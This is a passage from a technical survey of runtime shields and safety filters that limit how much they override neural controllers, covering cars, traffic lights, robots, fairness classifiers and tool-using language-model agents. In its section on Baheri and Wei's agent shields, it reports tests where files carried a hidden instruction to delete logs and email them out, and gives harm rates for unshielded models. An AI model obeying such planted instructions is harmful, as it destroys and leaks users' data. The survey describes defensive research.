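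In their case study, a car follows another that drives at a constant 50 km/h, and the gap must stay above 10 metres. The controller is faulty and accelerates too often. These are the main events:

| Time | Controller's command | Gap | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Accelerate | 98.9 m | Delays it until 1.29 s |
| 2.0 s | Accelerate | 100.6 m | Passes it on |
| 3.0 s | Accelerate | 104.7 m | Passes it on |
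| 5.22 s | – | 100.0 m | Inserts "cruise" |
| 9.0 s | Accelerate | 79.2 m | Suppresses it |
| 10.67 s | – | 70.0 m | Inserts "decelerate" |

Delaying a command by 0.29 seconds is a small change compared with suppressing it, because the plant still receives the command.

Sarwar and colleagues require "transparency", which means the enforcer must pass on every command that meets the specification and insert one only when a violation would otherwise occur. This limits when the enforcer intervenes but not how far its replacement may differ from the original command. When the current mode's condition is about to fail and no delayed command can help, the algorithm takes any command whose conditions hold, without looking for the one closest to the controller's last command.

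The enforcer is also transparent only with respect to the automaton, which is much stricter than the 10-metre requirement because it allows acceleration only when the gap exceeds about 100 metres. At 9 seconds, the car was driving at 19.4 m/s with a gap of 79 metres, so the automaton did not allow it to accelerate, even though a speed of about 32 m/s would still have been safe by the formula Sarwar and colleagues used to derive their thresholds. Their enforcer responded to each event in 4.67 milliseconds on average, but the case study covers a single fifteen-second run with a prepared list of commands.

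For commands with no natural numerical distance, designers can rank them instead. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a safety monitor for robots that work alongside people, in which each possible intervention has a severity. A computer-checked proof shows that for every state s and every permitted action a,

severity(monitor's action in s) ≤ severity(a)

If the designers rank slowing down as less severe than stopping, for example, the monitor never stops the robot when slowing down is permitted. The proof guarantees that the monitor chooses the least severe permitted action according to the ranking, but the designers are responsible for making the ranking reflect how much each action disrupts the work.

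### When the nearest command disrupts more

When a command has several parts, the distance between two commands depends on the units and weight given to each part. Suppose a robot's network outputs a speed and a rate of turning, and the robot can avoid an obstacle either by reducing its speed by 0.3 m/s or by increasing its rate of turning by 0.4 radians per second. If the filter compares these numbers directly, it slows the robot down. If the designer gives turning half the weight, the distance for turning falls to 0.2, and the filter turns the robot instead. Rodríguez and colleagues let engineers define their own measure of distance, but the engineers still have to decide how to weight each part.

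Even with a good measure of closeness, choosing the nearest safe command at each step can prevent the controller from ever finishing its task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a controller that brings the plant to its target from every starting point may lose this ability once a filter changes its commands. *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) shows this in simulations where filters created new resting points beside obstacles and the system settled there instead of at its target.

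For example, suppose a robot's network always commands 1 m/s straight ahead, and a flat-faced pillar stands in the way. Once the robot touches the pillar, it may not move forward. The nearest permitted command is to stand still, which is at a distance of 1 from the network's command. Moving sideways at 1 m/s would take the robot around the pillar, but that command is farther away, at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. The filter therefore stops the robot, and because the network keeps repeating its command, the robot stays there forever.

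An earlier correction would have changed the commands much less in total. If the pillar is 10 metres ahead and the robot has to move 1 metre sideways to pass it, a sideways speed of 0.1 m/s for ten seconds is enough. At one command per second, that is ten changes of 0.1, or 1 in total. The nearest-command filter changes nothing at first, but once the robot has stopped, its total grows by 1 every second.

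The same difficulty affects shields that select the nearest number. Their safety game guarantees that a safe output exists at every later step, but the selection does not depend on how large later corrections will be. The nearest safe number is also often at the edge of what is permitted, where a small disturbance can make another correction necessary.

*Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) compares the nearest-command filter with filters that are optimal over a whole run. For a system like the robot that drives towards a wall, doubling the correction gives such a filter. In place of min(k, d), it sends

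u = min(k, 2d − k)

At 2 metres from the wall, where the network outputs a speed of 3 m/s, the nearest-command filter reduces it to 2 m/s and the doubled filter reduces it to 1 m/s. At 1 metre, the doubled filter makes the robot back away. The filter is "optimal" only in a limited sense, because the method starts with the filter and constructs a cost function for which that filter is best. A designer with a different cost function might still prefer the nearest-command filter's smaller correction.

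A more direct approach is to estimate how much intervention each command will make necessary later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds such a learned estimate to a barrier filter. The barrier condition remains a hard constraint, so a wrong estimate can cause unnecessary changes but cannot make the filter choose a forbidden command. Among the permitted commands, the filter minimises the size of the immediate correction plus a penalty that applies when the estimated future intervention exceeds a set tolerance. The designer sets the penalty's weight. If the ordinary filter's command stays within the tolerance, the new filter sends the same command.

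If it does not, the filter may change a network command that the barrier permits, which the ordinary filter never does. In the example with the pillar, an accurate estimate could make the filter steer aside while the way ahead is still clear. How often it does so depends on the tolerance, the weight and whether the estimate fits the network it is correcting.

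## Weighing interference against performance

The shields described so far enforce requirements that a network must never break, but other requirements are a matter of degree. If a traffic light keeps the longer queue waiting for another ten seconds, drivers lose some time, but there is no deadline by which the light must change. Avni and colleagues, in one of the two 2019 papers that Katz cited, therefore assigned one penalty to overriding the controller and another to poor performance. Their algorithm computes the shield with the lowest combined penalty.

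### Two scores and one weight

Their main example is a traffic-light controller at a crossroads. The shield works on a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. A state lists how many cars are waiting on the north, east, south and west roads. Each count is capped, so with a cap of six, a queue of 40 cars counts as six. Giving north and south a green light removes one car from each of those queues. Each of the four roads then gains either one car or none, with all 16 combinations equally likely.

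Two weighted automata score each run. A weighted automaton is a state machine that reads the record of a run and assigns a penalty to every step. Its value for an endless run is the long-run average of those penalties.

- The behaviour score reads the plant's states and the actions the plant receives. In most of the experiments, it charges the difference between the number of cars waiting north and south and the number waiting east and west.
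- The interference score reads the controller's action and the action the shield issued. The simplest version charges 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so its long-run average is the share of steps that the shield overrides.

Because an automaton has memory, the penalty for an override can depend on what happened before it. For example, the penalty can be 1 for an override and 2 for each further override directly after it, which favours short interventions. Different replacements can also have different penalties. A single interference score can therefore combine how often, how long and how far a shield departs from the controller.

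The designer then chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1. The algorithm looks for the shield that minimises the expected value of

λ · interference + (1 − λ) · behaviour

when the controller acts so as to make this value as large as possible. At λ = 0, overrides are free and the shield can ignore the network. At λ = 1, only overrides cost anything, so the shield never intervenes. Avni and colleagues suggest a high λ for a good controller and a low one for a poor controller.

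### When an override is worth its price

Suppose an override costs 1 and lowers the behaviour cost by Δ. It is worthwhile if λ < (1 − λ)Δ, which is the same as

λ < Δ / (1 + Δ)

For example, suppose two cars are waiting on each of the north and south roads and one on each of the east and west roads, and the network gives east and west the green light. That leaves four cars waiting in one direction and none in the other, whereas an override would leave two in each. With random arrivals included, the expected difference between the two directions is 4 without the override and 0.75 with it. Δ is therefore 3.25, and the override is worthwhile if λ is below about 0.76.

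Looking one step ahead is often not enough. Suppose one car is waiting at a red light, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. Turning the light green reduces the penalty by 0.2 over a single step, so the override is worthwhile only if λ is below 1/6. But if the network would otherwise keep the car there for ten steps, the override reduces the total penalty by 2 and is worthwhile for any λ below 2/3. The shield also has to count the overrides it will need later, since the network may undo a correction at the next step.

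### A game over the long-run average

Avni and colleagues account for later steps with a stochastic mean-payoff game. At each step, the controller picks an action, the shield keeps or replaces it, and chance determines the next state. The controller tries to maximise the long-run average of the weighted cost, and the shield tries to minimise it.

A position in this game consists of the state of the traffic model, the states of both automata and, when it is the shield's turn, the controller's action. Two histories that end in the same position leave the same game to play. In games of this kind, each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position, so the shield does not need to store earlier positions.

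The finished shield is therefore a lookup table. If the model has n₁ states, the automata have n₂ and n₃ states, and there are m actions, the table has n₁ · n₂ · n₃ · m entries. Each entry gives the action to issue, so the shield does no optimisation while the plant is running.

Combining the two scores into one number also makes the game solvable. No general algorithm exists for stochastic games in which a player minimises two long-run averages separately, and even without chance, the player can need infinite memory. For the combined score, Avni and colleagues use strategy iteration, which starts with any strategy for the shield and improves it round by round. This can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, but usually takes few in practice.

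### Traffic-light experiments

Avni and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control two junctions in a traffic simulator. Its 16 inputs are the number of approaching cars and their accumulated waiting time for each road at each junction. It has two hidden layers, with 604 and 1,166 neurons, and four outputs, one for each combination of lights. Training ran for 100 rounds and took about an hour and a half. In each round, cars arrived for 1,500 simulated seconds, and the simulation then ran for another 2,000 seconds without new cars.

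The shield had 2,592 entries, one for each pairing of two actions with 1,296 states (six possible lengths for each of four queues, or 6⁴). It took up about 60 kilobytes, compared with about 3 megabytes for the network. Each junction had its own copy.

The experiments measured the total waiting time of all cars in the city, which is not the score that the shield minimises. A shield that is optimal in the game could therefore still have made traffic worse. With traffic like that in training, the result depended on λ:

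- At low values, the shield intervened more often and waiting times rose. It used only the queue lengths at its own junction, and its choices were worse than the network's.
- At λ = 0.4, waiting times were shorter than with the network alone.
- From λ = 0.5, the shield never intervened.

For most values of λ, the shield changed well under 10% of the actions. The value at which it stopped intervening differed between set-ups, so a designer has to find a suitable λ by simulation.

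The shield helped more when traffic differed from the training data. In one test, Avni and colleagues took a network trained on evenly distributed traffic and ran it during a rush hour on the north-south road. They raised the penalty for queues on that road, and the shield shortened waiting times for most values of λ below 0.7. Raising the penalty worked better than changing the arrival probabilities in the model.

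Another test compared networks trained with different shares of through traffic on a main road, from 65% to 90%. Without a shield, the network trained at 90% did better than the one trained at 65%, even when the actual share was 65%. With one shield computed at λ = 0.4, the differences between the networks shrank considerably.

The clearest case was a network trained on too little variety. It worked well for about half of the simulation, then kept the main road's light red, and traffic stopped across the whole city. With a shield, 20 overrides were enough to keep traffic moving. Katz's rule against repeated actions also targets stuck controllers, but an engineer has to anticipate the fault and set a deadline. Here, the growing queues made an override worthwhile, so nobody had to anticipate the fault.

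Avni and colleagues also used the penalty for waiting to add bus priority without retraining the network. They penalised the shield when buses waited, with λ controlling how much priority the buses received. At low values of λ, buses got through faster but traffic as a whole got slower.

### Worst-case controllers and inaccurate models

Avni and colleagues point out that treating the controller as an adversary is crude, because the network and the shield usually have similar objectives. In the red-light example, a worst-case controller would keep the car waiting, so it makes sense for the shield to override at once, even though the real network might have changed the light one step later.

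They also note that the shield is optimal only for the simplified model. The method does not relate costs in the model to costs at a real junction, so the optimality guarantee does not apply there.

Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, worked on both problems. They describe the controller's choices by probabilities, which leaves the shield as the only player. The game then becomes an ordinary optimisation over a Markov decision process, which is much faster to solve:

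| Queue cut-off | Worst-case controller | Controller described by probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.3 s | 0.079 s |
| 9 | 632 s | 0.158 s |
| 10 | More than 900 s | 0.224 s |

The faster shields performed as well as the older ones, but they no longer protect against the worst case. If the network starts to behave differently, the shields rely on outdated probabilities until the next update.

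To keep the model accurate, Pranger and colleagues update it while the system runs. For each state and action, the model stores a count for every state that could follow. After each observation, the algorithm multiplies these counts by a factor below 1, so that old traffic patterns gradually lose influence, and adds 1 to the count of the state that followed. The estimated probability of a state is its count divided by the total. If a queue has exceeded its cut-off, the algorithm raises the cut-off. It computes a new shield at regular intervals, which was every 500 seconds in the experiments.

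In the first test, a controller at one junction switched the lights every 20 seconds. After 500 seconds, traffic shifted so that 65% of cars used one road. The adaptive shields reduced the total waiting time by orders of magnitude. They did the same in a simulation of part of Helsinki, where six junctions had shields and a blocked highway sent traffic through side streets.

The first test also shows how strongly the model affects interference. Pranger and colleagues tried override penalties of 5, 7 and 9. The initial cut-off was three cars, so the model could not represent a difference of more than three between the two directions, and at the higher penalties the calculated benefit of an override was too small to justify it. As the cut-offs rose, these shields intervened more, until all three shields intervened equally often and performed equally well despite their different penalties.

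A controller with a fixed schedule is easy to improve when traffic changes. Pranger and colleagues did not test with networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, leaving that to future work.

### Choosing which agent to override

When one shield supervises several agents, it often has to choose which agent's action to change. Suppose two warehouse drones are about to enter the same row of shelves. Holding back either one would prevent a collision, but one may have a more urgent delivery.

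*Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) presents a method in which the designer assigns penalties to these choices. The shield enforces a safety property, so it may intervene only after the agents' combined output is wrong, and the penalties determine which correction it makes. If every correction has a penalty of 1, stopping one drone counts as being as bad as stopping both. A penalty of 1 for each affected drone favours stopping only one. The designer can also set a higher penalty for a particular drone so that the shield avoids interfering with it where possible.

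The shield minimises the worst-case total cost from its first change until it can pass on an output unchanged again. A k-stabilising shield limits only how long this interference may last. Bharadwaj and colleagues assume that the agents produce at most b wrong outputs in a row, since otherwise the shield might have to intervene forever. The calculation ignores errors after the shield has handed back control, so it suits agents that rarely make mistakes.

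With two agents on a grid and b = 2, the game had 887 states and the shield took about five minutes to compute. With three simulated drones and b = 5, the game had 750,000 states and the shield took 3.7 hours.

The minimum-cost correction may always affect the same agent. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore define a fair shield, which must leave an agent alone infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to correct others instead. This rules out overriding one agent forever but allows a thousand overrides of the same agent in a row. The experiments covered minimum-cost shields but not fair ones.

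### Fairness as a hard limit

Cost can also decide when to intervene if a requirement applies to a whole series of decisions. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) considers a classifier that recommends accepting or rejecting applicants one at a time, for example for jobs or loans. The shield may reverse a recommendation at a cost, which can be higher if the classifier is more confident. After T decisions, the acceptance rates of two groups may differ by at most κ. This limit is a hard constraint, so there is no λ. The algorithm finds the shield with the lowest expected cost among all those that always meet the limit.

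It works backwards from the last decision. Let v(h) be the lowest expected future cost after a history h. After T decisions, v is 0 if the acceptance rates are within the limit and infinite if they are not. For earlier histories,

v(h) = Σₓ θ(x) · min{ v(h, keep), c(x) + v(h, reverse) }

where x describes the next applicant's group, the recommendation and the cost c(x) of reversing it, and θ(x) is the probability of x.

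Suppose one more applicant from group B must be accepted, and only two applicants remain, both from that group. The classifier rejects the first, and reversing this carries a penalty of 2. It will reject the second with probability 0.8, and reversing that would carry a penalty of 3. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the shield accepts the first applicant. If the penalty for reversing the first decision were also 3, the shield would wait.

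The number of possible histories grows exponentially with T, but the acceptance rates depend on only four counts, the applicants and acceptances in each group. The algorithm stores one value for each combination of counts, so its computing time is polynomial in T. If the estimated probabilities θ are wrong, the shield may interfere more than necessary, but it still meets the fairness limit. Avni and colleagues' shield has no comparable guarantee, so an error in its model can also harm performance.

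The tests used four datasets, including records on income and credit, and classifiers trained with and without fairness methods. Across 100 decisions, the classifiers broke the limit in 44% of cases without shields and never with them. With κ = 0.1, accuracy fell by less than 9%. The loss was sometimes much higher for equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who should have been accepted. On the German credit data, with gender as the protected attribute, enforcing this limit reduced accuracy by 52% to 54%.

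Meeting a limit in each period does not ensure that the combined record meets it. Suppose one person from group A and 49 from group B apply in the first period, and the system rejects everyone. In the second period, 49 people from group A and one from group B apply, and the system accepts everyone. The groups have equal acceptance rates in each period, but overall the system has accepted 98% of group A and 2% of group B. Cano and colleagues therefore also developed a shield that they recompute from the full history at the start of every period. It met the limit in every test run, while a shield computed once and reused met the limit on acceptance rates in about 96% of runs.

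### Intervening at random

A shield that enforces a limit on a running average may do nothing for a long time and then take over completely when the average reaches the limit. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, make this transition gradual. Their shield changes decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the average moves away from a chosen pivot.

Suppose two companies have paid the same amount for advertising, but a platform shows company A's advert 65% of the time. Let ζ(μ) be the probability that the shield replaces one of A's adverts when A's share so far is μ and lies above the pivot. The share then settles where

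0.65 · (1 − ζ(μ)) = μ

For a final share of 0.5, ζ(0.5) must be about 0.23. The shield then changes 15% of all decisions (0.65 × 0.23) in the long run. No other rule could reach an equal share with fewer changes, because each change removes only one of A's adverts. The pivot must be below 0.5, for example at 0.4, because ζ is zero at the pivot and the platform keeps pushing the share towards 0.65.

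If any share up to 0.6 is acceptable, a shield that intervenes only at this limit changes 5% of decisions in the long run, but the share stays close to 0.6. Aiming for an equal share triples the interference. Cano and colleagues let the designer specify a tolerated range for the running average and a target for its long-run value. A steeper function ζ makes violations of the range less likely but interferes more strongly. The algorithm therefore uses binary search to find the least steep function that keeps the probability of a violation below a set threshold.

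### Adjusting the pressure towards a goal

In Avni and colleagues' method, the designer fixes λ before computing the shield. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield whose strength a user can adjust while the system runs. The shield also enforces liveness properties, such as "visit the charging station again and again", which most shields do not enforce.

The shield needs a controller that gives a probability for each action. From the specification and a map of which states can follow which, an algorithm computes a strategy template, a list of conditions that many different winning strategies meet. The shield applies each type of condition differently:

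- If an action is unsafe, its probability becomes zero.
- If the controller may take an action only finitely often, the shield subtracts γ from its probability for each time the controller has taken it.
- If the controller must keep taking some action from a group, the shield adds γ to the probabilities of these actions for each missed opportunity. The count starts again once the controller takes one of them.

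The shield then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ, and rescales again. The user sets γ, which determines how quickly the pressure builds.

Suppose that each time a robot passes its charging station, it keeps working with probability 0.95 and charges with probability 0.05. After five missed opportunities, γ = 0.1 raises the weight of charging to 0.55, which rescales to a probability of 37%. With γ = 0.01, the probability is just under 10%. If θ is 0.01, charging becomes certain after 940 missed opportunities at γ = 0.1 and after 9,400 at γ = 0.01, although the robot will almost certainly have charged long before then. A user could choose a small γ for normal operation and raise it when the battery runs low.

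Anand and colleagues measure interference by how much the shield changes the action probabilities. They prove that if the template contains only conditions of the third type, suitable values of γ and θ can make the average change as small as the user likes. They also prove that the shielded controller's discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less, can come as close as desired to the original controller's if the specification can be achieved from every state.

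These results assume no deadline. The smaller γ is, the longer the robot may postpone charging, but a robot with a real battery cannot wait indefinitely. The bound on interference does not apply to actions that the controller must stop taking. If the network relies on such an action, no choice of γ avoids a lasting change.

### Forbidding actions within a risk budget

Some actions are so harmful that the designer wants to limit their probability directly. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) compute shields for language models that call software tools, for example to read, write or delete files. The designer sets a risk budget, the highest acceptable probability that any controller behind the shield causes irreversible harm during a task.

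The shield represents the situation as a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write, and lists the permitted tool calls for each combination. One call, "halt", hands the task to a person and is always available. The algorithm estimates from logs how likely each call is to lead to each next state. It then calculates the risk for the worst controller and the worst probabilities consistent with the logs.

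Allowing only "halt" meets any budget but makes the agent useless. The algorithm therefore starts with every call permitted and removes one at a time until the risk is within the budget. It prefers removals that meet the budget immediately and, before that point, ranks calls by

reduction in risk / (how often the task needs the call + a small constant)

Suppose the constant is 0.01. Removing a call the task never needs and that lowers the risk by 0.02 scores 2. Removing one with a usage of 0.2 that lowers the risk by 0.04 scores only about 0.19, so the algorithm removes the unused call first. Minimising the number of removals would not work, because the easiest way to prevent harm might be to block the few calls that every task begins with. Where possible, the algorithm also avoids removals that make the goal unreachable.

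Baheri and Wei do not claim that the result is optimal. Removing one call at a time can be misleading. If two calls in the starting state are equally dangerous, removing either one does not reduce the worst-case risk, because the worst controller uses the other.

On a test grid with known probabilities and a risk budget of 10%, the shield forbade about half of the available moves. Its calculated risk was 7.2%, but the true worst-case risk was 0.9%, so the shield was much stricter than necessary. This is partly because the method discards surplus log entries to keep its statistical guarantee valid. If it could use them all, it would forbid about a quarter of the moves.

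In a simulated file system, a simpler version of the algorithm forbade 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and call. A rule that blocked every combination seen fewer than ten times in the logs forbade 80.2%. Baheri and Wei then placed one shield over a scripted agent and several language models. In about a quarter of the 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the logs and send them out by email. None of the controllers caused harm with the shield:

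| Controller | Harm without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Blocked calls per 100 executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |

For the largest model, the shield blocked only the deletions prescribed in the hidden instructions, and the success rate did not change. The 3-billion-parameter model often tried to change file permissions before it had confirmation. The shield blocked the call and prompted the model to choose again, and the model then sought confirmation. If the shield had replaced the first forbidden call with "halt", the task would have ended there.

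## Fitting the rule to one particular network

Most shields are built to handle anything a controller might do, so the same shield works with any network. But it also checks actions in states where the network never makes a mistake, and its fallback may control the system quite differently from the network. Since 2019, several groups have instead analysed the particular network and fitted the rule to it.

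### Running the shield only where the network may be wrong

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 networks for each of two navigation tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves through a two-dimensional space to a target. In Mapless Navigation, a robot crosses an unknown arena using only its own sensors. The five best networks for Particle World reached the target in about 95% of trials and never collided in 100 trials, but a verification tool still found inputs that would make each of them steer into a wall.

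An ordinary shield prevented the collisions, but it slowed the controller down by a factor of 31 to 40 because it checked every action. It changed only 5% to 11% of them. Verification-guided shielding does much of this checking before the system runs, in five steps:

1. Splitting: a program called ε-ProVe divides the network's input space into boxes and tests sample points in each. If it finds no unsafe output, it marks the box safe. Otherwise it splits the box further or marks it unsafe.
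2. Verification: sampling can miss a mistake, so a verification tool called Marabou tries to prove that the network is safe throughout each box marked safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box becomes unsafe.
3. Clustering: in Particle World, about 60,000 unsafe boxes remained on average, and searching such a long list at every step would waste much of the time saved. A clustering algorithm merges them into fewer, larger boxes. These may include some safe inputs, so the shield runs more often than it has to, but they still cover every unsafe box.
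4. Encoding: a solver turns the boxes into a logical formula and simplifies it.
5. Shielding: at each time step, the system runs the shield only if the current input lies in an unsafe box. Elsewhere it executes the network's action unchecked.

In the tests, evaluating the formula from step 4 was slightly slower than searching the boxes, so Corsi and colleagues left that step out. Verification took longest, at 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network. These are the ranges for the five networks in each task:

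| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the guided shield runs | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Slowdown with the shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Slowdown with the guided shield | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

The benefit depends heavily on the network. In Mapless Navigation, three networks needed the shield on fewer than 4% of steps, and the other two needed it on more than half. Corsi and colleagues skipped Marabou's proofs for this task to save time, so the safe boxes are based only on sampling, and the shield would miss any mistake inside them.

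### Fewer checks and fewer changes

Running a shield less often saves computing time but doesn't necessarily reduce interference. Where the network's actions are all safe, a maximally permissive shield would have left them unchanged, so switching it off doesn't affect the plant. Switching off a stricter shield can affect the plant. For example, the controller-based shields of Rodríguez and colleagues replace some safe outputs because the shields follow a single strategy.

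Marabou's proofs also concern one decision at a time. If an action makes a collision unavoidable three steps later, the proof excludes that action only when the engineer's safety condition covers it.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, extended the method to robots whose controllers are too large to verify. They split the controller in two. A large pretrained model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons then computes the action from this list and the robot's position or distance readings. Only the small network has to be verified, and the check covers every possible list, so the result holds even if the large model encodes the image incorrectly.

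They measured both how much of the input space they could certify as safe and how many actions the shield changed:

| Task | Inputs certified | Actions changed | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
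| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the shield, no robot broke a safety requirement in these tests. The certificate is statistical because it comes from ε-ProVe's sampling. The target was 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified space is unsafe.

Certifying more of the input space did not always mean fewer changes. The indoor robot with the off-the-shelf model had a larger certified region than the one with the custom model, yet the shield changed about nine times as many of its actions. Corsi, Kim and Fox prove a bound that explains why:

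share of steps in the uncertified region ≤ d · μ

Here μ is the uncertified share of the input space, and d is the highest density with which the robot visits any part of that space. If the robot visits all inputs equally often, d is 1, and the custom model, with a μ of 0.211, would need the shield on at most 21.1% of steps. But d may be 5 for a robot that spends much of its time near obstacles, and the bound is then useless because it exceeds 100%.

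The shield changed just over 1% of the off-the-shelf model's actions, but the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. On a physical robot, however, the success rate over 18 runs was 61% with or without the shield, and collisions fell from 28% of runs to none with it.

### A backup policy that imitates the network

In Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, the fallback is a simple program that imitates the network and is easy enough to verify. One example is a controller that keeps a pendulum upright. The state consists of the pendulum's angle η and its angular velocity ω, and the program has the form

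θ₁η + θ₂ω

The algorithm runs this program in simulation, compares its commands with the network's, and adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ to bring them closer together. Unsafe states carry a large penalty. A solver then tries to prove the program safe by finding a polynomial E with three properties:

- E(s) > 0 in every unsafe state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state s.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the plant from s to s′.

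Under the program's control, E never rises, so a plant that starts in the region where E ≤ 0 stays there and never becomes unsafe. This region is called an invariant of the program. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the algorithm tries again with a smaller set of starting states. It then writes further programs for the starting states not yet covered.

While the system runs, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies in the invariant, the system executes the network's action. Otherwise, it executes the program's action for that step.

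The safety guarantee depends on the model of the plant and not on the network, so retraining the network could make overrides more frequent but could not make the combined system unsafe. With verification-guided shielding, engineers would have to repeat the verification after retraining, because the safe boxes were verified only for the old weights.

The shield is usually not maximally permissive, because its invariant contains only states from which one simple program stays safe, and a more sophisticated policy might stay safe from others too. A polynomial of higher degree can describe a larger invariant, but it can also add computing overhead. When Zhu and colleagues raised the degree from 4 to 8 for a simulated car, overrides fell only from 128,851 to 123,671, while the overhead rose from 7% to 27%. For the pendulum, the same change cut overrides by about a quarter and barely affected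 the overhead.

In their main pendulum example, Zhu and colleagues trained a network to keep the angle within 90 degrees, then tightened the limit to 30 degrees without retraining the network. Over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, the network entered the unsafe region 41 times without the shield. The shield prevented this by overriding 414 decisions, or 0.008% of the total.

They tested the method on 15 control systems. In seven, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. In the others, the number of overrides per failure varied widely:

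| System | Failures without shield | Overrides with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a 23-degree limit | 60 | 65 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 47 | 1,799 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 |
| Oscillator with 18 variables | 371 | 93,703 |

In the platoon, the network often followed one rejected action with another, so the shield had to intervene several times before the cars reached a state the network could handle. All of these overrides were necessary, but 26% of those for the oscillator were not. Zhu and colleagues attribute the unnecessary overrides to the penalty for unsafe states, which made the program resemble the network less closely.

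The programs were safe on their own, but they performed worse than the shielded networks in all 15 systems. The cart took 1,913 steps on average to settle under its program, compared with 681 under the shielded network.

### A rule with one threshold

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, wanted a rule that is cheaper to run and intervenes less. Their tool, Aegis, starts from a program sketch, a template with numbers left blank, and fills in the blanks. This is the complete rule it produced for a quadcopter, where c is the network's command and η and ω are the angle and angular velocity:

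κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

If |c − κ| > 0.59, execute κ. Otherwise, execute c.

For example, if η = 0.5 and ω = 0, the backup command κ is −0.24. A network command of −0.5 differs from it by 0.26, so the system executes it. A command of 0.5 differs by 0.74, so the system executes −0.24 instead. With the rule from Zhu and colleagues' method, the system has to predict the next state and evaluate a 15-term polynomial to make the same decision.

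Aegis finds the numbers in four stages:

1. It changes the plant's state and command slightly, measures the response, and derives a linear model of the plant.
2. A standard method from control theory, the linear-quadratic regulator, supplies a first backup policy. It balances deviations from the desired state against the size of the commands.
3. Aegis computes all the states from which this policy stays safe forever in the model. If a permitted starting state is missing, it serves as a counterexample, and Aegis adjusts the policy and checks again. For a pendulum, one such counterexample was an angle of 20 degrees with an angular velocity of 20 degrees per second.
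4. Bayesian optimisation sets the threshold. It tries a value in simulation, then uses the results so far to predict which value to try next.

The last stage looks for the threshold that minimises

log(V + 1) − N / (I + 1)

where V is the number of safety violations, I is the number of overrides, and N is the number of overrides that were necessary to prevent a violation. The second term rewards a high share of necessary overrides, which is different from a low number of overrides. Suppose two thresholds both prevent every violation. One leads to 12 overrides, 10 of them necessary, and the other to 110 overrides, 100 of them necessary. The formula gives −0.77 for the first threshold and −0.90 for the second, so Aegis would choose the one with 110 overrides.

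In practice, Aegis did intervene less than the older method. Shi and colleagues compared the two on eight control systems, again with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. The networks alone broke a safety requirement in 7.9% of runs, and neither shield allowed a violation. The averages were:

| | Zhu and colleagues' method | Aegis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added computing time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s | 2.2 |
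| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB | 3.9 |
| Overrides per 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 | 1.5 |

One version of the pole on a cart accounts for more than 60% of the reduction in overrides, with the number falling from 1,941 to 1,133. Without that system, the ratio of overrides before to overrides after is about 1.3. For a platoon of four cars, the number fell only from 18 to 17.

Aegis gives up part of the older method's guarantee. Its proof covers only the backup policy running alone from the permitted starting states. A network whose commands stay within the threshold could still gradually steer the plant into a state from which the backup policy cannot recover. Only the simulations test for this, so safety depends on the choice of threshold. When Shi and colleagues used random thresholds, 11.7% of runs broke a requirement, more than with no shield.

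The form of the rule also prevents small corrections. In the quadcopter example, every override changes the command by more than 0.59, because the rule accepts any command within that distance of the backup command. Aegis therefore does well at keeping overrides infrequent but does not limit how much each one changes the command.

Aegis slowed the networks more than would be expected from the number of overrides. On average, the networks reached a steady state in 13.3 steps on their own and 23.6 with Aegis, close to the 25.1 steps that the backup policies took alone. Aegis intervened about once every three runs, so each override would have to delay the steady state by roughly 30 steps to explain the difference.

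### The smallest change to the weights

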